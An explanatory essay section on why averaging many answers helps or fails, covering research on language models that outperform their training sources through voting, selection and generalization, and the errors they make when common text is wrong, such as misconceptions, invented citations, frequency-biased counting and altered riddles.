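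Famous cases such as Galton's ox lead people to expect too much from averaging. According to Douven, recent large analyses of professional forecasts suggest that the mean or median is often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random, and that the wisdom of crowds may seem like a general law partly because striking successes get attention. Professional forecasters tend to follow the same news and statistics, which would make their errors similar. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, averaging even an infinite number of forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 11%.

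A modest advantage on each question can add up over many questions. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* draws on more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. The crowd beat its average member overall, though its performance varied a lot from question to question. Because it was also more consistent than individuals, it did considerably better than them over a whole set of questions. For example, a crowd that ranked 30th out of 100 on every question would rank near the top overall if its members' ranks kept changing between first and last.

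A crowd can outrank most of its members without being much more accurate than they are. Alexander reports a forecasting contest in which the combined forecast of 500 people scored better than 84% of them. If most forecasters have similar scores, a small improvement can move a forecast ahead of a large share of them.

### A checklist for trusting a crowd

Before relying on a group's combined answer, it is worth checking four things:

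- Relevant knowledge: do the members know anything that bears on this particular question? General intelligence or a good record on easier questions isn't enough, because a majority that leans the wrong way gets worse as it grows.
- Weakly correlated errors: do they rely on different evidence and methods? If they all read one report, the number of people matters much less than the quality of the report.
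- Separate judgement: did they commit themselves before seeing other people's answers? A group that wants to talk can record its first answers and then discuss them, which preserves the original spread and still lets people share what they know.
- A suitable rule for combining: does the rule fit the kind of error people make, and did someone choose it in advance? The median or geometric mean is safer than the mean when a few guesses may be enormous. When most people may share a misconception, a majority vote is a poor choice, and the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that proves more common than people predicted, may do better.

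## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes, but the model can still outperform all of those people at a task. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that a model transcends the people it learned to imitate when it scores higher on a task, on average, than any one of them. They call these people experts, though an expert may be quite bad at the task. The paper shows that a model cannot transcend its experts if it samples from an exact copy of its training distribution, but can if it gives only its most likely answers.

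### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best expert

Suppose k experts answer the same kinds of question. Expert i answers with probabilities fᵢ, giving perhaps A 70% of the time and B 30%. Each training example pairs a question with one expert's answer, and every expert is equally likely to be the one who supplied it. Zhang and colleagues also assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the plain average of the experts' probabilities:

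f̄(answer | question) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(answer | question)

A model that samples from this mixture is right as often as the experts are on average, so it can't be right more often than the best expert. If three experts are right 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, the same as if it picked one of them at random for each question and gave that person's answer.

Giving some experts more weight than others doesn't help if the weights are the same for every question, because a weighted average has the same upper limit. Weights that vary by question can help, because a lawyer might then supply most of the answers about law. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later work.

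### Low temperature as a vote

At temperatures near zero, the model gives only the most common answer in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this answer scores better on average than the best expert, the model beats that expert at every temperature below some threshold. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts.

For example, suppose three writers each give the right answer, A, half the time. When they are wrong, the first says B, the second C and the third D. An equal mixture of the three gives A a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, then divides each by their total. The squares are 1/4 for A and 1/36 for each wrong answer, which add up to 1/3, so A's probability rises to 75%. As the temperature approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%.

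Suppose instead all three writers say A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Squaring gives 0.16 and 0.36, so A's share falls to about 31%.

| Temperature | Right answers when the writers' errors differ | Right answers when the writers share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature favours the most common answer, whether or not it is true. Similarly, in the jury theorem, a majority vote magnifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong.

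The gain in the first case depends on having several writers. A model that had learned from the first writer alone would give A and B equal probabilities at any temperature. A becomes the most probable answer only when the three writers are mixed, because the wrong answers are then split into smaller groups.

"Majority" is a loose word for this kind of vote. A can win with less than half of the total, as long as it is more common than each other answer. The vote also adds up probabilities rather than counting each writer's favourite answer. Suppose two writers each say B 51% of the time and A 49% of the time, and a third always says A. Counting favourites, B would win by two to one, but the mixture gives A 66%, so the model answers A.

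Zhang and colleagues define temperature unusually, replacing each probability p with e^(p/T) instead of p^(1/T). Under their definition, even a temperature of 1 changes the learned distribution. In the example with differing errors, it would lower A's probability from 50% to about 32%. The two definitions agree as the temperature approaches zero, and the proof about voting relies only on that limit, so it holds for both.

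The proofs also cover a case where most of the experts know nothing about any given question. Suppose there are ten subjects and ten experts, each of whom knows a different subject perfectly and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time. On every question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so the mixture gives the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong answer 22.5%. Near zero temperature, the model is always right. One knowledgeable expert in ten is enough, but only because the other nine don't favour any one wrong answer. A real model would also have to learn this fairly small difference in probability from limited text.

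### A test on chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings give an accepted measure of skill. They trained models on games between people on Lichess, a chess website. Each model had 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and another from players up to 1500.

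To rate a model, the team had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally score more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. These models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

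Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The team took 100 games by the model limited to 1000 and compared its low-temperature move in each position with moves sampled at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes many of these mistakes.

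The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those games were not diverse enough. In positions that occur often, they found that moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among players rated up to 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The 1500 player lacks knowledge that can't be gained by combining the moves of players at the same level.

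This explanation fits the theory, but three models are too few to test it well. The two successful models both stopped improving at about 1500, which may be about as well as a model of this size can play without being given the board position. That limit would produce the same pattern even if the stronger players' games were diverse enough. Training larger models on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

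*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had already described a similar effect in a chess program that imitates people. Maia has nine versions, each trained on players of a different strength, and according to the paper every version plays better than the players it learned from. The paper compares playing the version trained on players rated around 1100 to playing a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

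Maia still makes many human blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a position where the versions of Maia for weaker players, up to a rating of about 1500, predict a tempting but wrong move. Choosing moves by committee doesn't correct an error like this if all the members are tempted by it.

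### A hundred unreliable sources

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. In denoising, many sources address the same question and their separate errors cancel out. In selection, the model gives the answer of the sources who know the subject. In generalization, the model combines what different sources know into an answer that none of them had.

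To study these separately, they built an artificial world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. For example, a character called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss. The pattern of connections came from Wikidata, a public database, but the names were invented, so a model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated sources, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete the facts.

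In the denoising experiment, each source gave the true version of a fact with a fixed probability and otherwise gave a false version drawn at random. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on 100 sources that each had 20% of the facts right. It then completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the sources' 20%.

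About 20 of the 100 sources agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 are scattered over many wrong ones, so the right answer usually gets the most votes. In a yes-or-no vote, members who are right only 20% of the time would almost always produce the wrong result. The right answer also needs many sources to stand out. With five sources, the chance that at least two have the right answer is only about 26%, so most questions would have no clear winner.

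Abreu and colleagues made the errors independent by design. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when they aren't by training models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. If a model only reproduced these frequencies, the correct solution would get 50% of the total probability given to it and all the wrong solutions the error-generating method could have produced. In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they all followed one false rule. Models with up to 3.08 billion weights also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

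Training can therefore favour correct answers even before anyone lowers the temperature, whereas the proofs assume exact imitation. The advantage was small, and models with fewer than 86 million weights didn't show it on these problems. With one false rule of a different design, models did give some of the rule's probability to the correct answers instead, so it's unclear which consistent errors a model will learn in full.

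The difference was larger when the models wrote out solutions themselves, taking the most likely token at each step. The 86-million-weight models were right 53% of the time after training on random errors and 36% after training on a consistent wrong rule. This is what voting would predict, since random errors split the wrong votes among different answers and a shared rule doesn't. The models favored the wrong rule even more once it was more common than the truth. In a related set of tests where 80% of the solutions followed the rule, the models preferred its answer in 90% of comparisons.

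### People write more about what they know

When non-experts share a misconception, a model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it write more about the subject. Suppose ten people have ten different professions, and on questions of law the lawyer is right while the other nine all make the same mistake. If everyone writes about law equally often, 90% of the text is wrong, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat the mistake even more often. But if the lawyer writes 30 posts about law for every one that each of the others writes, 30 of every 39 posts are right, or 77%.

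If the same is true of the other nine professions and subjects, a model that imitates all this text is right 77% of the time, even at temperature 1, while each person is right on only one subject in ten. This doesn't contradict the proof that exact imitation can't beat the best expert, because here the writers' weights change with the question.

The lawyer still scores higher in law, at 100% against the model's 77%. A model can thus outperform every one of its sources on a broad test while losing to a specialist in each subject. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that discusses cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal ease. Such a chatbot may have broader knowledge than anyone without outperforming any specialist in that specialist's subject.

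For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both:

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0

The average is over all the test questions, and both differences depend on the question. The condition means that, on the whole, the better source on a question must also write more about it. The condition isn't sufficient. If a is better than b and writes more than b on every question, the average is positive, but mixing in b's answers only makes the model worse than a.

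In the experiment, the researchers divided the artificial world's facts into 5,000 topics and gave each source a different level of knowledge on each. A source wrote down a fact with probability

α × (source's accuracy on the topic) + (1 − α)

When α is 1, a source that is 90% accurate on one topic and 5% accurate on another includes facts from them at those rates. When α is 0.8, the rates are 92% and 24%, so the text contains far more from sources writing about topics they know little about. The model's accuracy rose steadily as α increased from 0.8 to 1. With enough sources, it became nearly perfect, even when each source knew only 1% of the facts.

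This supports the claim that a model can gather knowledge from many specialists. It is weaker evidence that selection overcomes shared misconceptions, which was the reason for studying selection. The researchers seem to have drawn each source's false facts separately, as in the denoising experiment, so the sources would not have tended to share the same wrong answers. Voting could then explain part of the result.

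People on the web may not write mostly about what they know. Physicists write most physics papers, but people who know little about nutrition or the economy still post about them. The selection of knowledgeable writers should therefore help a model more in some subjects than in others. A prompt that resembles a specialist's writing should also help.

### Combining facts that no one person had

In generalization, nobody in the training data has the complete answer. One person may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another may know who governs Galadron Abyss. Researchers call "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" a two-hop question because answering it requires both facts.

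Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, a one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, on paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 examples of two-hop facts in which one source knew both parts, so that it could learn the form of the answer. It then got 34% right on two-hop questions that no source could have answered, compared with the 20% it would have scored by guessing the most common answer of the right kind. The model completed the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them. Giving it several phrasings of each single fact raised its two-hop score to 37%.

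Some success might be expected because training may favour simple solutions. Memorizing two-hop answers takes one entry per answer, whereas combining facts takes one entry per single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the method of combining them. Combining is therefore simpler once there are enough two-hop examples. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, it should have been simpler here unless the method took a lot of storage. The modest score suggests that training doesn't reliably produce the simpler solution.

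The model's score rose to over 60% when it was allowed to write down the intermediate answer first. Abreu and colleagues point out that the task then requires selection rather than generalization, because for each step at least one source has the answer.

Other experiments suggest the same. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on made-up facts could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, but could sometimes combine one with a fact learned in pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the models recalled people's birth years almost perfectly. When the question also required combining two facts, only the largest models, with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, were right about half the time, and most of the others did little better than chance.

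Of the three routes, only denoising is the wisdom of crowds in the sense of the previous section. Selection relies on finding the right specialist, so it can work even when the crowd as a whole is wrong. Generalization is like working something out from what two people have told you. So outperforming the people it learned from doesn't by itself show that a model behaves like a crowd.

### An answer as a vote of documents

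One simple picture of how a model answers combines voting with selection. Imagine that the model has memorized its training documents. When a question arrives, every passage that resembles it votes for whatever followed that passage, and passages that resemble it more closely get more weight:

probability of an answer = (total weight of passages followed by that answer) / (total weight of all passages)

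Suppose three textbook passages, each with a weight of 0.8, support A, and ten forum posts, each with a weight of 0.2, support B. A has the greater total weight, 2.4 to 2.0, although B has more than three times as many passages. Post-training can be modeled as a change in the weights that makes passages resembling reliable sources count for more. If it raised each textbook passage's weight to 1.2, A's share of the total weight would rise from 55% to 64%.

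The wisdom-of-crowds analogy explains much about the answers a model gives immediately. When a model states that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it has almost certainly not checked the proof. It is repeating reliable texts, as most people do. The analogy also explains why a model can be more reliable than a typical writer without evaluating any evidence, and why the model tends to fail where nearly all the texts are wrong.

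But voting can't be the whole explanation, because a vote can only return an answer that some passage supplies. Even fairly early models could answer simple sums that were unlikely to appear anywhere in their training text. Resemblance also has to be something a much simpler program could judge. If we broadened it to cover these sums, for instance by counting two differently worded problems as alike whenever they have the same solution, recognizing the resemblance would require most of the ability that voting was supposed to explain.

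Large models now provide much stronger counterexamples. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to combine real facts immediately, with no written reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for OpenAI's older GPT-4. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

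Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that required adding two facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. In all these tests of Gemini, Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 to the prompt, which raised the two-hop score from 46% to 60%, but the addition score only from 87% to 89%. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned out of view, since Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which doesn't have this problem, correctly answered 86% of the addition questions when the prompt repeated each one five times.

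In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage chains of roughly four or five reasoning steps, though the test was informal and used only 24 prompts. One question asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew a country's national drink, and identified the country only by its flag. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in one. On a question about an airport, Astra's accuracy fell from 100% when the prompt named the city to 20% when Astra had to work out the city in three further steps.

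Subramani made up many of these questions for the test, so it is very unlikely that any document contained the answers to them as asked. The models must have retrieved separate facts and combined them. These results also show that the 34% in the artificial world was not a general limit on language models. The wisdom-of-crowds analogy fits even less well when a model reasons in writing, because voting could explain at most some of the individual steps.

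### From small experiments to deployed models

The proofs and small experiments refute the general argument that a model trained to imitate people can't outperform the best of them. They don't show how much of a deployed model's accuracy comes from voting, selection or generalization. In the artificial world, the researchers knew which facts each source believed. Nobody knows this about the people who wrote the text on the web, so nobody can calculate what the best of them would score or how often these writers make the same errors.

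Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary language models, with 163 million to seven billion weights, on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The models did better at lower temperatures, which shows that their most likely answers were better than their random samples, as denoising predicts. This doesn't show transcendence, because the experiment compared each model with itself at different temperatures, not with the people whose writing it had learned from.

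Low temperature is also less important in practice than it was in these experiments. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause repetition or worse results on difficult maths and reasoning. Some newer models don't let users choose a temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that these models ignore the setting. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that two Google models also ignore it.

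Post-training may make an assistant give the same answer almost every time, even at temperature 1. This resembles the effect of a vote, but the answer need not be the one that was most common in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models may repeat factual errors from their training text and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions, which a low temperature would have made more frequent.

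None of the three routes explains how a model could discover something that doesn't follow from what its sources knew. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise, and Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call skill discovery from their classification. These are limits of imitation, and they don't necessarily apply to models also trained with rewards for correct results.

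## When the common answer is wrong or answers an easier question

Combining many writers' answers doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, as in the previous section's example. Models can also fail when few people have written about a subject, or when a question looks like a more familiar one. An ordinary person would make some of these mistakes too. Others depend on how often a number or phrase appears in text, which has little effect on how hard the task is for a person.

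### Misconceptions that people write down

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that a model gives because it is likely in the training text. The paper presents 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied only, "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion weights, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

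The best-performing model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also counted answers that were both true and informative. By that measure the model scored 21% and the participant 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This fits the imitative falsehoods explanation, because a larger model learns the patterns of its training text more closely, including popular errors. But the team's choice of questions could also have produced this result. In writing 437 of the questions, they discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which counts against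 that model in particular. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The decline also appeared in models the team had not used to choose questions, and larger models did better than smaller ones on questions that had the same wording pattern but did not involve misconceptions.

The 94% figure doesn't show whether an ordinary person would make the same mistakes, because it comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. GPT-3 said that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, and many people do believe that. Some of its other answers are less typical of people. When asked who "really" caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, GPT-3 blamed the US government. Most people wouldn't say that, but people who write "really" in such a question are often promoting a conspiracy theory, so that answer is more likely to follow this wording in text. GPT-3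 also said that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Novels and fan discussions could make that answer common in text even if few readers believed it.

These results come from models that predate most of today's post-training. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger, and developers have since done this. Early models trained this way did better on the test, though still much worse than the human participant. As the previous section noted, post-training reduces common misconceptions. A high score on *TruthfulQA* would now be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have learned them.

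### When a minority knows the answer

A crowd can contain the right answer even when the majority is wrong. Most people in one study said Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they knew only that it is a large, historic city there. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to find such minorities. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

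The method works because people who know the less obvious answer usually know the obvious one too. People who said yes to Philadelphia expected nearly everyone to agree, and even those who said no expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many yes votes. Fewer people voted yes than predicted, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

Giving more weight to confident people can't reliably do the same. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions, the one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Everyone in the model reasons perfectly from what they know. They know how many people would vote yes in each case, but not which case is real. The average predictions below follow from the paper's figures.

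| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if it were the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions, however, differ between the two questions.

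In tests with people on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Participants in the general-knowledge test mostly predicted that votes would split nearly evenly, which left little for the method to correct. The gain can be large in pricing modern art. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The method can't help when nobody in the crowd has the relevant evidence.

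Low-temperature sampling resembles an ordinary vote, so a model that had learned only people's answers to the Philadelphia question would repeat the majority's mistake. Also asking the model to predict people's answers may not help, because models tend to give nearly identical answers about what they think and what most people think. But written text can carry some of the same information as people's predictions. Someone who knows about Harrisburg may write that many people wrongly think the capital is Philadelphia, while someone who believes it is Philadelphia has no reason to mention Harrisburg. A model could learn from such sentences that the common answer is wrong. This might partly explain why models can correct famous misconceptions, though Prelec and colleagues tested only people.

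### Rare and disputed subjects

On some subjects, a model has hardly any crowd to learn from. Waldo and Boussard argue in *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024) that a model gives the most common response in its training text. They expect this response to be right when there is plenty of text and general agreement, because people mostly try to describe the world accurately. They expect more errors on obscure or controversial subjects.

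To test this, they put five prompts to Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini every week from 27 March to 29 April 2024. The prompts asked for:

- two papers on ferroelectric polarization, a topic in materials science;
- four uncommon quotes by Barack Obama;
- an account of how Tolstoy and Dostoevsky inform Vladimir Putin's justifications for invading Ukraine;
- a three-word completion of "climate change is";
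- a completion of "Israelis are".

The systems failed most clearly when asked for papers. All four formatted citations correctly, but the complete citation was rarely accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 at first named authors such as "John Doe" and "Jane Smith", and later named real materials scientists who had not written the papers. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini sometimes named people who had written papers together, but not the one cited.

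The evidence on controversy is weaker. Waldo and Boussard found that the systems handled polarizing subjects more carefully, though with some errors, but one of the prompts, "Israelis are", has no correct completion to compare an answer with. Both versions of ChatGPT gave accurate Obama quotes even when prompted for uncommon ones. The study reports no scores, and the companies kept changing three of the four systems during the test. It also has no comparison questions on familiar, undisputed subjects, so it can't show how much obscurity or controversy reduces accuracy.

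In a larger test that isolates the effect of obscurity, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*Embers of Autoregression*, 2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures. It answered correctly for 99% of the people mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least. It gave the correct date for the singer Carrie Underwood, but gave 16 November 1960 for Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960. Every person in the test had a birthday listed on Wikipedia, but GPT-4 had to answer without looking anything up.

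People also know more about celebrities than about obscure figures. But an ordinary person who didn't know Hanegraaf's birthday would normally say so, and someone who had never heard of ferroelectrics wouldn't invent two papers about them. Giving a precise false answer isn't typical of people, but we would expect it from a system that has learned what usually follows a request for a date or a citation. Leon Furze points out in *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026) that such an answer looks exactly like a correct one, so readers get no warning.

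Written reasoning helps little with this problem, because thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing birthday. Search can, since a model that finds the right page only has to read the date, however rarely it appeared in training. The hard part is then finding and choosing sources. Even in 2024, ChatGPT-4 cited Bored Panda, an entertainment website, for three of its Obama quotes, as a person in a hurry might well do.

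Researchers still test newer models for invented facts about less famous people. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, since he could recognize every error. He also tested whether models could detect such errors, and the best ones identified known false statements with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means finding every false statement with no false alarms. A second check could therefore catch many invented facts that a single answer would include.

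### Answering an easier question

Sometimes the information is available, but the answer fits a different question. Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), use the term "attribute substitution" for a common human form of this, in which someone answers an easier question in place of a difficult one, usually without noticing. Asked how likely it is that a shy, tidy man is a librarian, people may judge how closely he resembles their idea of a librarian, which ignores how few librarians there are. The Philadelphia mistake has the same form if people answer whether the city is important instead of whether it is the capital.

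In attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question in place of the one asked. This differs from leaving a long task unfinished, because the person does complete an answer. Which questions are easier depends on who is answering. An easier question for people usually requires less effort or knowledge, while an easier question for a language model may be one whose answer appears often in text, even if people find it hard. A model can therefore make an error of this kind that a person would not make.

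We can tell the two kinds of error apart by changing how common a task or answer is in text while keeping the task about equally hard for people. McCoy and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments roughly this way. They argue that tests made for people tend to reveal people's weaknesses and miss those that only models have.

### Thirty letters or twenty-nine

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a string of 30, and it answered 30. It also answered 30 when the string had 29 letters. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

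The main counting experiment used 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100 items. Longer lists are harder, but accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number in web text more closely than its size. When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with frequency and 0.76 with size. To further separate frequency from size, the team picked numbers at least twice as common as each of the two numbers on either side. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers than on their neighbours, although both groups had the same average size.

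An uncertain system that has learned which answers are common would be expected to do this. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

odds of 30 over 29 = (frequency of 30 / frequency of 29) × (fit of the letters with 30 / fit with 29)

Suppose 30 is ten times as common as 29, and the model's rough estimate from the letters favours 29 by five to one. Combining the two gives 10 × 1/5, or odds of two to one for 30. If the model numbers the letters as it goes, the evidence for 29 might rise to a thousand to one. The odds are then a hundred to one for 29, so the popularity of 30 hardly matters.

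The same pattern appeared in other tasks. Each row compares GPT-4's accuracy in a common and a rarer case.

| Task | Common case | Rarer case |
|---|---|---|
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% (likely sentence) | 2% (random words) |
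| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare rules) |
| Form a word from the first letters of other words | 76% (common word) | 67% (rare word) |

A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the team encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is fluent English and begins with the same letter, but otherwise has little in common with the message.

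People make some similar mistakes. Someone who loses count near 30 may well say "about 30". McCoy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The researchers expect that a person decoding a message would also change an unlikely "owl" to "own" if that made a sensible sentence. But someone who shifts letters one at a time does the same work for 12 places as for 13, and is unlikely to end up with a message about an apocalypse. The team did not test people on these tasks, so this difference is a well-supported expectation that has not been measured.

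GPT-4's difficulty ratings also gave little indication that it had struggled. The team took fifteen counting, swapping and cipher questions it had answered wrongly and asked it to rate how difficult each had been, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). It rated every question 1, whereas a person who had lost count would usually know.

Models that reason in writing show this weakness much less. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview of OpenAI's o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% of the time from second letters, the rarer task.

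o1 still did better on some common cases than on rare ones. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order, but only when the lists were made harder by starting every word with "i". For many of the rarer cases it wrote more reasoning, even where its final accuracy was the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that frequency may affect both how o1 writes its reasoning and how it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

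That preview dates from September 2024, and the follow-up didn't repeat the counting test. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that earlier research found explicit reasoning makes models count letters reliably, but greater size and fine-tuning don't. This agrees with the calculation above, because going through the letters one by one gives the model strong evidence, so its answer should depend less on which number is common.

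### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs for *The Riddle Riddle* by changing a few words in riddles from the internet. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on each riddle. They also gave 100 adults three original and three altered riddles each.

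| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there, whereas people more often missed the trick in the originals. A model that copied the average person would have done better on the altered riddles.

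Memory explains much of the difference. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This has the form of attribute substitution, but the easier task for a model is recalling a famous answer, even though people find the altered riddle easier than the original.

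People can make this kind of mistake when they know the original. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so they compared models that knew many of the riddles with people who didn't. People who had memorized the riddles might have done worse on the altered versions. Models may therefore be making a mistake that people also make, but they can make it on far more subjects because they remember far more text.

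*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that the best of 11 models scored almost perfectly on 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 variants. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Gemini answered 10 to a famous puzzle about locker doors and wrongly gave the same answer to a trivial version. That project told its puzzle writers to check that large models failed on each new version, so its examples show that the weakness exists but exaggerate how often a model would fail on a randomly altered puzzle.

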